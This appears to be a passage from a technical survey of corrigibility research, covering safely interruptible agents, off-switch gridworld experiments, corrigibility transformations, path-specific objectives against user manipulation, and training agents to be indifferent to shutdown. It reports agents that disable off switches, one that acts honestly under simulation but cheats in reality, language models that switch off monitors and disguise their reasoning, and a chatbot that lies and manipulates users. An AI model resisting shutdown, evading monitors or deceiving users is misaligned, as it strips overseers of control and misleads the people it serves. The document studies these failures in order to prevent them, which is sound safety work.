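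Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, people shut it down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot may learn to stay in, although its designers still want the boxes fetched.

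The first step is to make the interruption part of the robot's behaviour. If people cut the power, the robot's algorithm treats the interruption as something bad that happens outdoors. If an override instead makes the robot take the action "stop", its records show that it went outside, stopped and earned nothing. Whether it then avoids going outside depends on how its algorithm calculates the value of going there.

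### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the old estimate part of the way towards a new target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state the agent has reached, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next, even if that action is forced.

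To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose each job is a separate episode, with no discounting. Once the robot is outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and stopping is worth 0.

| Algorithm | Next action it counts | Going outside | Sorting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one | 1 | 0.6 |
| Sarsa | The one that happened | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Safe-Sarsa | One drawn from the robot's own policy | 1 | 0.6 |

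The Q-learner learns from the rain that stopping outside is worth 0, but it still values going outside at 1 because it could carry a box once there. It also has no reason to seek interruptions, since it could choose the forced action itself. Sarsa instead averages over what happened, so it keeps the robot indoors.

Safe-Sarsa is Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version of Sarsa. When an override forces the robot's next action, the update instead uses an action drawn from the policy the robot would otherwise have followed. The rest of the algorithm stays the same.

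### What the proof covers

Orseau and Armstrong describe an interruptible agent as a mixture of two policies:

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

The agent's own policy is $\pi$, the override is $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, $I(s)$ is the probability that state $s$ triggers an interruption, and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys a triggered interruption at time $t$. This last probability must start below 1, because a robot that people stop on every trip never learns the value of carrying a box. It then rises towards 1.

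"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa are safely interruptible in the limit, meaning that the value of the agent's own policy approaches that of the best policy for a world without interruptions as training goes on. Sarsa fails in a two-state example where one option gives a reward of 0.9 per step and the other gives 1 but exposes the agent to interruption. With a discount of 0.5, the higher-reward option is worth 2 without interruptions and the safe one 1.8. Once the agent obeys at least half of the interruptions, the value of the higher-reward option falls below 1.75, so Sarsa learns to avoid it.

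The proof assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often, while exploring less and less. These conditions are hard to meet when there is a shutdown button, because an agent that tries every action will also try disabling the button. If it can do so permanently, the states with a working button are no longer reachable. Restarting the world after each episode solves this in a simulation, but a real warehouse can't be restarted.

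The agent also does not always obey interruptions while it is learning. One schedule that meets the proof's conditions lets the agent ignore an interruption with probability $1/\log t$. This probability is still about 7% after a million steps, but the agent draws again at random at each step, so it would ignore three interruptions in a row only about 0.04% of the time. Designers can multiply the 7% by any positive constant below 1, but the agent then gets fewer chances to learn. Orseau and Armstrong ask whether the probability of obeying could rise faster.

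The theorem for Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa covers exact tables of values, not the neural networks that approximate them in larger problems. Its definitions also allow any tie-breaking rule, so if two routes have equal value and one disables the button, the agent may take either. The guarantee is therefore permissive, and like utility indifference, it can fail when disabling the button brings a side benefit.

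### The off-switch experiments

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of this problem. An agent crosses a grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Each episode lasts at most 100 steps. The agent's path goes through a cell that has a 50% chance of holding it there until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by first stepping on a button, but that makes its path longer.

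Two agents that were recent at the time, A2C and Rainbow, were each trained for a million steps with small neural networks. A2C, which like Sarsa learns the value of the policy it is following, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not press it. The results cover the best 15 of 20 runs for each agent.

Rainbow's good behaviour depended on two details of the code. First, when the override replaced the agent's move "left" with "up", the program had to record "up". If it had recorded "left", Rainbow would have treated the failure to move left as a fact about the world. Second, Leike and colleagues switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that estimates values from several actual steps at a time. In another gridworld, that feature quickly made the agent take account of changes to its own behaviour, so it would probably have made Rainbow take account of interruptions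 too. The test was also fairly easy for a permissive guarantee, because the detour to the button took extra steps. This gave Rainbow a small reason to leave the button alone, and nobody tested it where the two routes were tied or where pressing the button had a side benefit.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, compared four algorithms on a version of the same grid, including Virtual Sarsa, Empirical Sarsa and an evolution strategy. Virtual Sarsa takes its next action from the agent's own policy, as Safe-Sarsa does, while Empirical Sarsa is ordinary Sarsa. The evolution strategy tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most reward. They also used a grid with a flask of whisky, which gives a small reward but makes most of the agent's later moves random.

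| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The algorithms that ignore interruptions also ignore damage to themselves, because both appear as a change to the agent's chosen action. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording damage, such as the whisky's effect, as a fact about the world and the interruption as an override, but they have to know in advance which changes are damage and which are interruptions. Leike and colleagues had suspected that whether an algorithm ignores interruptions depends on whether it learns about the policy it is following, but Virtual Sarsa learns about the policy it is following and still ignores them.

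Virtual Sarsa was less reliable than it appears in the table. Individual runs switched between leaving the button alone and disabling it, and the average probability of disabling it rose near the end of training. Langlois and Everitt blame the fixed learning rate. Their theorem requires a shrinking rate, but they used a fixed one because learning with a shrinking rate was extremely slow on this task.

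Their third environment shows why an overseer might prefer an agent that ignores oversight. The agent can do a task in simulation or in reality, and cheating earns it 1 extra point in either. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the policy cheats in the simulation, the supervisor stops the agent, which loses 3 points. After ten million steps, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality, cheated everywhere and got caught almost every time. The evolution strategy learned to behave honestly in simulation and cheat in reality, which earned the most. All 100 runs of each algorithm gave the same result. Langlois and Everitt consider the agents that get caught arguably preferable, because they reveal the flaw in the reward.

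At the start of training in this experiment, Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa chose reality and did the task honestly, because the program broke ties by taking the first action in a fixed order. They stopped doing so as soon as they learned that the actions had different values.

### Later work on interruptions

These experiments used tiny worlds and algorithms that are no longer typical. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with a policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly to favour actions that turned out well. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods can easily be made safely interruptible. When Langlois and Everitt tried one on a simple task with modified actions, it behaved differently from the other four algorithms they tested, and they did not work out why.

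*Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026) partly answers whether learning algorithms ignore interruptions. In policy-gradient training, when someone fully overrides a step, that step contributes nothing to the update, so the policy can stay unreliable in situations where people often intervene. The agent still isn't indifferent to interruption, because its earlier choices get less credit if they led to an override that reduced its reward.

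Another option is to hide the lost reward from the learner. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, point out that switching off learning during an interruption doesn't do this, since the agent still collects less reward in that trial. They propose moving the interrupted agent into a simulation, where it keeps collecting reward and believes it is still working. The simulation must be good enough to fool the agent, which seems much harder to achieve with a capable agent than with a robot on a grid.

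Recent work often uses "interruptible" in other senses. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) measures how well web-browsing agents adapt when a user changes the instructions halfway through a task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build stop mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. These mechanisms don't change the agent's motives. Cullen and colleagues list only three proposals for shutdownable agents with experimental support: safely interruptible algorithms, a method by Rubi Hudson, and their own method, which trains agents to choose at random between longer and shorter runs.

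### Acting as if refusal were free

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, changes the agent's goal and its options together. First, the agent gets the ability to refuse any shutdown request or change of goal at no cost. It then has no reason to spend effort on preventing requests. Next, it gets a new reward for each action, equal to the long-run value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. Finally, it gets a bonus $\delta$ for accepting:

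$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta \cdot [\,i = \text{accept}\,]$$

The agent's choices depend only on this immediate reward, so the possibility that accepting a request may end its work doesn't affect them. It also gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives, so it gains nothing by provoking one. Hudson proves that, until the first request, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that refuses every request. The proof assumes that the goal places no value on its own survival and that the world treats both agents alike.

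Suppose that for the parcel robot, carrying on is worth 100, disabling the button takes 2 units of effort, and $\delta$ is 5.

| Action | Refuse requests | Accept requests |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 100 | 105 |
| Disable it | 98 | 103 |
| Disable it and keep parts worth 3 | 101 | 106 |

In every row, accepting beats refusing by 5. This is a prohibitive guarantee against refusal, and it holds even if the robot mispredicts the value of an action, because the error affects both columns equally. But the bonus doesn't protect the button. If the button's parts are worth 3, the robot dismantles it, and although the robot would still accept requests, none can arrive. A larger $\delta$ wouldn't help, because it would add the same amount to every row. The guarantee is therefore only permissive against ways of blocking requests. Hudson says in a footnote that the transformation doesn't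 strictly discourage preventing updates when the agent loses no value by doing so, and recommends making the agent lose at least a little value if it disrupts the channel. As with Holtman's car factory, the loss also has to exceed any side benefit.

Hudson tested the method on a grid where a tile on the way to the goal had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down unless the agent refused or had pressed a disabling button. Over 64 training runs, the transformed agent accepted shutdown 89% of the time, close to the maximum, and pressed the button 3% of the time. An ordinary agent accepted shutdown 6% of the time. An agent that couldn't refuse pressed the button in 62.5% of runs, as one would expect if blocking one way of avoiding shutdown makes another more attractive.

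The comparison with a third alternative is less informative. One agent got 128 points for accepting shutdown, four times the value of the goal, yet accepted only 9% of the time. Since accepting was its best option, it had probably not finished learning. All the agents began with 512 practice episodes in which they refused every request, so the experiment partly measures how fast each method undoes that training.

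In a second test, agents collected fruit, and picking certain supervised fruit triggered a request to change their goal. The transformed agent accepted between 95% and 98% of the requests, depending on how much fruit there was. The agent that couldn't refuse learned to avoid supervised fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked 0.33 pieces per episode, compared with 7.8 for the ordinary agent.

Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would stop them if their reasoning revealed that they intended to cheat. When the models could switch off the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. With a prompt based on the transformation, the rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated about as often, which the prompt had told them to do. But the new prompt also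 told them explicitly not to disable the monitor, so the result may show only that they follow instructions. Hudson suggests applying the transformation in training, which would be a better test.

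## Removing the incentive to manipulate users

People's preferences are much harder to specify than a shutdown button, and a content recommender, which picks the posts each user sees, may be able to raise its score by changing those preferences. Users with strong, predictable tastes are easier to please than users with broad tastes, so a recommender rewarded for clicks may do better by narrowing people's interests than by catering to the interests they already have.

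A comment on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) gives the example of a recommender that suggests five posts in a row and tries to get as many clicks as possible. The user leaves the site after not clicking on a suggestion. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on a first panda post, but reading about pandas turns the user into an enthusiast who clicks on every later panda post. Five cat posts get $0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + \dots \approx 0.97$ clicks on average, and five panda posts get $0.4 \times 5 = 2$. The recommender therefore shows pandas to someone who prefers cats. If we count changing the user's tastes as unsafe, the safety margin is $0.97 - 2 = -1.03$.

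### Instrumental control incentives

Everitt and colleagues analyse such cases with causal influence diagrams. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility and other relevant facts, and arrows that show which nodes affect which others. In the recommender's diagram, one arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks. A second path runs from the posts to the user's later opinions and then to the clicks.

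An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if it can affect its utility by way of $X$. Let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would take if the agent made some other decision $d$. Leaving out what the agent observes beforehand, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$E_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d}] \neq E_{\pi^*}[U]$$

Here $U_{X_d}$ is the agent's utility if its decision stays the same but $X$ turns out as if the agent had chosen $d$. In the example, the optimal policy shows five panda posts and gets 2 clicks. If the recommender still showed the panda posts but the user had the opinions they would have had after seeing cats, each panda post would have a 40% chance of a click, and the expected total would fall to 0.66. Since 0.66 differs from 2, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

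If a diagram has no directed path from the decision through $X$ to the utility, no choice of numbers can produce an instrumental control incentive on $X$. If it has such a path, some choice of numbers does, but the diagram doesn't show whether the actual numbers do or how strong the incentive is. The definition also excludes things the agent can't affect. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* that under an earlier definition, a chess program had an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if it had no way to do so.

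Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive to manipulate users by rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences. The recommender then gains by suggesting posts that the original user would like, but not by changing the user's opinions. The model must not absorb the effects of earlier posts, so they suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if it were offered on its own. One objection, raised in the comment with the panda example, is that learning from one post per user would leave very little usable data. Real recommenders pool clicks from many users, which makes it hard to separate a person's original opinions from those the recommender has influenced.

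### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues generalise this approach. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle (hard to specify a reward for) and manipulable (easily made worse by deliberate action). A person's political beliefs may be delicate. So may the price of an asset, because the law may forbid a trading program to influence it deliberately. The code that calculates an agent's reward can also be delicate, because once the agent has changed it, it may no longer penalise the change.

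Under a path-specific objective, designers score the agent as if the delicate part had developed as it would under a default action. If $a$ is the agent's action, $\bar a$ is the default and $Z$ is the delicate part, then

$$\text{score}(a) = E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})]$$

Everything else responds to $a$ as usual. Causal indifference does something similar for the shutdown button. Suppose the default in the panda example is a post that does not change the user's tastes. The table shows the scores for three users who differ in how likely they are to click on a first panda post.

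| Chance of clicking on first panda post | Score for five cat posts | Score for five panda posts | Actual clicks from panda posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.97 | 0.66 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 2.5 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 1.38 | 3.0 |

The first user now sees cats, with a safety margin of 0.31. The second user's case is a tie, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether they become an enthusiast. The third user liked pandas better from the start, so the recommender shows pandas and changes the user's tastes as a side effect. The margin for this user is −0.41, so even a permissive guarantee fails if every change in taste counts as unsafe. The method guarantees only that the change in taste adds nothing to an option's score.

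Designers also have to choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to simulate how the delicate part would develop under a trusted policy. When nobody can simulate the whole system, they suggest using a rule for how the delicate part tends to develop or freezing it at its current value. Beyond a single step, experiments alone generally can't reveal the correct scores, because the scores depend on combining the effects of one action with preferences that would have followed another, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

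A second example shows how such an agent responds when the delicate part changes anyway. An agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent barges them into the river to get past. If the designers fix the person's position at "on the path" when they calculate the score, the short way is worth nothing and the agent goes the long way round. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short way.

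Farquhar and colleagues also consider a clumsy version that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes barges the person by accident and then uses the opening, so it earns 1.43 points on average. If barging lost the agent 11 points, as the designers would have wanted, the clumsy agent would average 0.9 and the ordinary agent −1.

### Why not forbid the influence?

In a footnote to *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people should be free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence. Forbidding only the bad changes would again require someone to write down which preferences are right.

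Forbidding all changes avoids that problem but gives the agent a new goal. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, notes that a penalty for moving users' opinions away from a baseline makes the agent's utility depend on those opinions, so the agent gains an instrumental control incentive on them and tries to hold them near the baseline. If a friend gets a user interested in chess, a recommender with this penalty has a reason to draw the user away from it. Carey thinks such a penalty is appropriate when designers know what they want, for example when political content creators are pushing users towards extremism and the recommender should counteract them.

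Developers could also try to filter manipulation out of the training data. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a chatbot based on a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users gave the chatbot poor ratings for admitting that a booking tool had failed, so it learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked for support with problems such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and behave well with nearly everyone else.

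Williams and colleagues then used other language models to remove problematic conversations from training. This helped somewhat, but the chatbot sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's results on safety evaluations but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Both remedies leave the incentive in place, and the subtler manipulation fits Soares and colleagues' warning about penalising deception without removing the reason for it. But removing the incentive is harder for a chatbot than for the panda recommender, because the designers would have to estimate how a user would have rated a conversation if it hadn't influenced them.

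### Manipulable and unstable states

An agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it, so Farquhar and colleagues also require the delicate part of the world to be stable, or robust to unmotivated action. Deliberate action easily harms a manipulable state, and actions taken for other purposes also harm an unstable one.

They compare a state that is manipulable but stable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They also draw on the distinction between safety and security in computing. If a program makes users type out a full command before it deletes their files, accidents become less likely, but an attack is no harder. A secret password would protect against both. Their method suits systems that are safe in this sense but not secure.

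More generally, the same condition indicates when a permissive guarantee is enough. Under such a guarantee, a tie-breaking rule, noise or a side benefit may determine what the agent does, which is acceptable if choices made on those grounds seldom do harm. Holtman's encrypted shutdown signal is fairly stable, because an agent is unlikely to crack the encryption by accident. A button whose cable lies across the parcel robot's route is unstable, because the robot may tear the cable out by driving to the next shelf. In the earlier formula $m = c - b$, tampering with a stable system has a high cost $c$, which few side benefits $b$ will exceed.

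A single harmful example can disprove stability, but no manipulable state can be stable under every possible behaviour, because some behaviours harm it by definition. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that stability is an empirical question and a matter of degree. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that designers can isolate, such as the code that calculates a reward, and for things that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

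In some simulations, however, recommenders changed users' tastes a good deal without any incentive to do so. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a recommender that plans for long-term engagement with a myopic one that considers only the user's next choice. The myopic recommender gains nothing from changing users' later tastes, but it still pushed users towards the same tastes as the planner did, though less strongly. Carroll and colleagues also trained a recommender with a penalty for moving users away from "safe" changes in taste, such as those that would occur if it showed items at random. On their measure of unwanted influence, the planner did 35% worse than the myopic recommender, which did 40% worse than the penalised one. The penalised recommender's lead is less informative than the myopic recommender's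 result, because its training objective targeted the same kind of influence.

### The recommender experiment

Krueger and colleagues built a simulated news service in which users become more interested in any topic recommended to them and visit more often if they like the recommendations. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. It learns only from its current accuracy, so this training does not reward it for making its audience easier to predict later.

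Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way of tuning learning systems. Twenty recommenders ran in parallel, and after every ten steps copies of the best fifth replaced the worst fifth. This selection favours recommenders whose users have become predictable. Over 20 trials, it raised accuracy faster, but users' interests also drifted faster and further. Typically, a single type of user dominated the audience after a few hundred steps. When compared at equal accuracy, selection caused more drift than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy, and it caused less at low accuracy. Krueger and colleagues call the original incentive "hidden" because changing users had always been rewarded, but the learner didn't act on that reward until the training procedure changed, even though the measure of performance stayed the same.

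One attempted fix was to move each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it wouldn't benefit from the changes it caused. This worked in simpler tests but not in the news service.

Farquhar and colleagues reran the simulation with ten types of user, ten types of article and 2,000 steps, and repeated it with 100 random seeds. They treated users' interests, but not users' loyalty, as delicate, because they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that determines which recommenders get copied, calculating it as if users' interests had followed a default. As defaults, they tried a random recommender, a simple rule for how interests grow, and interests frozen at their starting point.

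All three versions reduced the drift in users' interests by a similar amount, though using the random recommender as the default reduced it slightly more. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer. Moving recommenders between groups of users slowed the drift at first but increased it by the end, because it also made the recommenders more accurate.

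None of the path-specific versions stopped the drift. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some, because users always became more interested in what they saw. In this simulation, a more accurate recommender causes more drift whatever its incentives are, because it shows a user the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues present this as showing that removing the incentive isn't enough in an unstable environment. They don't say how much drift would be acceptable, because they don't know how users' preferences should behave.

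The simulation assumes that exposure increases interest, so it can't show how unstable real users are. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised experiment on a real platform that ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. The platform's recommender learned from how users behaved during the campaign and changed what it showed them, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign had ended. The experiment shows that a temporary intervention can have lasting, unplanned effects when a system learns from users' responses, but it doesn't test a recommender without an incentive to increase engagement.

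### Side effects that follow the reward

The puzzle box stays shut because fumbling is random, but a recommender selects posts for clicks, and the posts that get the most clicks may also be the ones that change people most. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the content a user finds most interesting also happens to be radicalising. As with the third panda user, the recommender would choose that content even if it gained nothing from the change.

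Armstrong and Gorman argue that the problem can be more serious when the protected variable is correlated with another one. In their example, an algorithm picks opponents for new players of a mobile game and tries to get the new players to spend money. A new player who loses to a skilled opponent with a flashy, expensive weapon overrates that weapon and buys it. To remove the incentive to cause this, the designers score the algorithm as if the player's ranking of the weapons hadn't changed.

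This works if the choice is between a plain sword and an expensive but equally good one. The player learns to use a sword either way, and with the original ranking they would buy the cheaper one. But suppose the expensive weapon is a mace. A player who loses to a mace learns how to use maces as well as overrating them:

| Opponent's weapon | Player learns to use | Player's ranking | Player buys |
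|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Sword | Equal | Sword |
| Mace | Mace | Mace is better | Mace |
| Mace (needed for the score) | Mace | Equal | Never observed |

The score depends on the last row, which the algorithm never sees. Its data fit two theories equally well, one that players buy maces because they overrate them and the other that players buy maces because they know how to use them. If the algorithm learns the second theory, it predicts a mace sale in the last row too and keeps matching new players with mace users, just as it did under its original objective. More data may help, but the few players who learn to use maces without overrating them may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks and whose behaviour then determines how the algorithm treats everyone.

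In reply, the researchers who proposed the original framework agreed that an agent can influence a variable without an incentive to control it. They renamed the "control incentive" the "instrumental control incentive" to distinguish instrumental control from side effects. Armstrong answered that the problem was more dangerous than a side effect, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were specifically manipulating the protected variable. This seems right for an agent that has to learn its scores from data. The graphical test is still valid, but it applies to an agent with the correct scores, and here the data don't determine them.

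A commenter suggests also protecting the player's knowledge of the game. This would close off that route, but each additional protected variable removes another way for the algorithm to earn its reward. If designers protect enough variables, the commenter notes, they might as well pick opponents at random.

In one of the simpler tests by Krueger and colleagues, a correlation had the same effect as an incentive. A learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating loses 0.5 points immediately and gains 1 point in the next round. The learner used Q-learning, and its objective counted only the current round, so it should have defected. But it usually repeated its last move, so it mostly experienced cooperation after cooperating and defection after defecting, and the first earned 0.5 points more than the second. Its estimates for the two moves therefore stayed close together,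 and in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, as if its objective included future rounds.

Carey proposes a separate concept, the impact incentive, for side effects. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy moves the variable more than a chosen distance from where a baseline policy would leave it. A diagram allows such an incentive whenever the agent's decision affects both the variable and the utility, even if the variable doesn't affect the utility. A recommender with a path-specific objective still meets this condition, because the posts it selects affect both users' opinions and its score. Since the diagram can't rule out a systematic effect on opinions, someone has to measure whether there is one.

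Carey also warns that whether an instrumental control incentive exists can depend on how the modeller draws the diagram. If we treat a Q-learning program as an agent that chooses actions to get reward, it has an incentive to shape the situations it will face later. If we define the agent as only the part of the program that picks the action with the highest estimated value, later situations no longer lie on the path to its objective, and the incentive disappears. The program is the same in both cases, so its side effects may be just as closely fitted to its reward.

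## Agents trained to have no preference about when they are shut down

Utility indifference works only while two values stay exactly equal, and Thornley's 2024 paper, *The shutdown problem*, explains why they seldom do. One of its theorems, as Thorstad restates it, concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone or make a press more or less likely. If the agent prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, it reliably makes a press less likely. If it has the opposite preference, it reliably makes a press more likely. The preference doesn't have to be strong, but the proof does assume, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button in itself.

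People can therefore rely on such an agent to leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of any two options or ranks them as equally good. For this kind of agent, having no preference means an exact tie, which Thornley calls a knife edge. If the parcel robot is indifferent between stopping at noon and working until evening, one extra afternoon parcel may lead it to resist shutdown, and a small bonus for stopping early may lead it to seek shutdown.

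### Preferential gaps

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes to avoid the knife edge by training agents to have incomplete preferences. In one example, a customer has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream. The customer prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint, but still has no preference between pistachio and mint with chips.

This is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains after an improvement to one option. If the customer had been indifferent between pistachio and mint, they would have preferred mint with chips to pistachio. Numerical values can't represent a preferential gap, because pistachio would need the same value as both kinds of mint, while one kind of mint would need a higher value than the other.

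"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

Thornley calls each possible life of an agent, up to its shutdown, a trajectory. The proposal is to train agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), which means they have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. An agent that cares about paperclips would prefer a two-step trajectory with five clips to a two-step trajectory with four. But it would choose at random between the two-step trajectory with five clips and a three-step trajectory with a million. The ice cream customer would form a preference if the shop put raisins in the mint, whereas the agent must still have no preference between trajectories of different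 lengths, however much better or worse one of them becomes.

A known weakness of incomplete preferences is that a series of swaps can leave an agent with something worse than it started with. The customer might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint. An agent that noticed this danger might complete its preferences to avoid it, which would undo the training. Thornley replies that the agent could instead make a plan and stick to it, for example by refusing the final swap. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past choices affect present ones like this, but designers only need agents that can do it.

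### From POST to allowing shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between short and long runs would not also resist shutdown at random. In the real world, a competent agent always chooses between gambles over how long it will run, and resisting shutdown only changes the odds of each length. A competent agent would not give any length a probability of zero, because then no evidence could change its mind and it would accept bets against that length on any terms.

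This is a good argument about ideal agents, but a language model may be less careful. If it treats deleting a shutdown script as certain to work, it faces the kind of choice that POST training teaches it to make at random.

Thornley next extends POST to gambles, using three conditions that competent agents should meet. One is that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. It follows that the agent has no preference between a gamble over short runs and a gamble over long ones.

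The next step is the principle that an agent won't pay to change the odds of outcomes it has no preference between. Suppose an ice cream shop spins a wheel to pick your flavour, and you have no preference between any of the flavours on it. You wouldn't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel towards one of them. Thornley thinks training will teach agents the same principle, because breaking it is wasteful. If a user doesn't care which of two identical cups of coffee a robot fetches, the robot wastes the user's money by bribing the barista to hand over the one on the right.

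The agent has no preference between lengths, so if it never gives anything up to shift the odds between things it has no preference between, it never gives anything up to shift the odds between lengths. Thornley calls this last condition Neutrality. More precisely, suppose the same lengths are possible under two options. If the agent likes what the first option gives at least as much as what the second gives at every one of those lengths, and more at some length, it reliably chooses the first.

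Because the agent has no common scale for runs of different lengths, we have to calculate the safety margin separately for each length $l$:

$$m_l = u_l(\text{allow}) - u_l(\text{resist})$$

Here $u_l$ is the agent's utility for runs of length $l$. Neutrality means the agent reliably allows shutdown if no $m_l$ is negative and at least one is positive. The probabilities of the different lengths don't appear in this condition.

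Suppose a paperclip-making agent learns that people want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, there is a 90% chance that its run lasts one step and produces 1 clip, and a 10% chance that it lasts two steps and produces 3. If it resists, it makes one fewer clip in the first step, but there is only a 10% chance of a one-step run, which produces no clips, and a 90% chance of a two-step run, which produces 2. Allowing shutdown yields $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.2$ expected clips and resisting yields $0.1 \times 0 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. An agent that maximises expected clips therefore resists, while a neutral agent allows shutdown because resisting produces one fewer clip whether the run lasts one step or two.

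The agent strictly prefers not to resist shutdown because resisting lowers its output. Neutrality only keeps the higher chance of a long run from outweighing that loss. The table shows what happens if resisting affects output differently.

| Effect of resisting | Clips in a short run (allow, resist) | Clips in a long run (allow, resist) | Neutral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1 clip | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | Allows shutdown |
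| Costs nothing | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | May do either |
| Gains 1 clip | 1, 2 | 3, 4 | Resists |

The parcel robot with Armstrong's correction term followed the same pattern, so the guarantee is still permissive. But with POST, nobody has to calculate a correction and keep it up to date. Even if a long run came to be worth three million clips, the neutral agent would give up its chance of a long run to save a single clip.

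Noise is also a concern because the margin is only one clip, however much is at stake. An agent that misjudges its output by more than half a clip may no longer recognize that resisting shutdown would reduce that output.

### When resisting costs nothing

So a neutral agent never resists shutdown when some way of allowing it is better for the agent than resisting at one or more lengths and no worse at any other. With more than two options, the proof also assumes that the agent never picks an option when it prefers another available one. Thornley thinks allowing shutdown is almost always better in this way, because resisting takes time, energy or computing power that the agent could use for its goals, but he grants several exceptions.

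An agent trained this way might still resist shutdown by accident. For example, the most convenient site for a paperclip factory might be on top of the shutdown button. The agent would then lose nothing by blocking the button, although it would leave the button alone if it were elsewhere. Thornley suggests building several separate ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. Farquhar and colleagues set the same condition, which they call stability, for delicate parts of the world.

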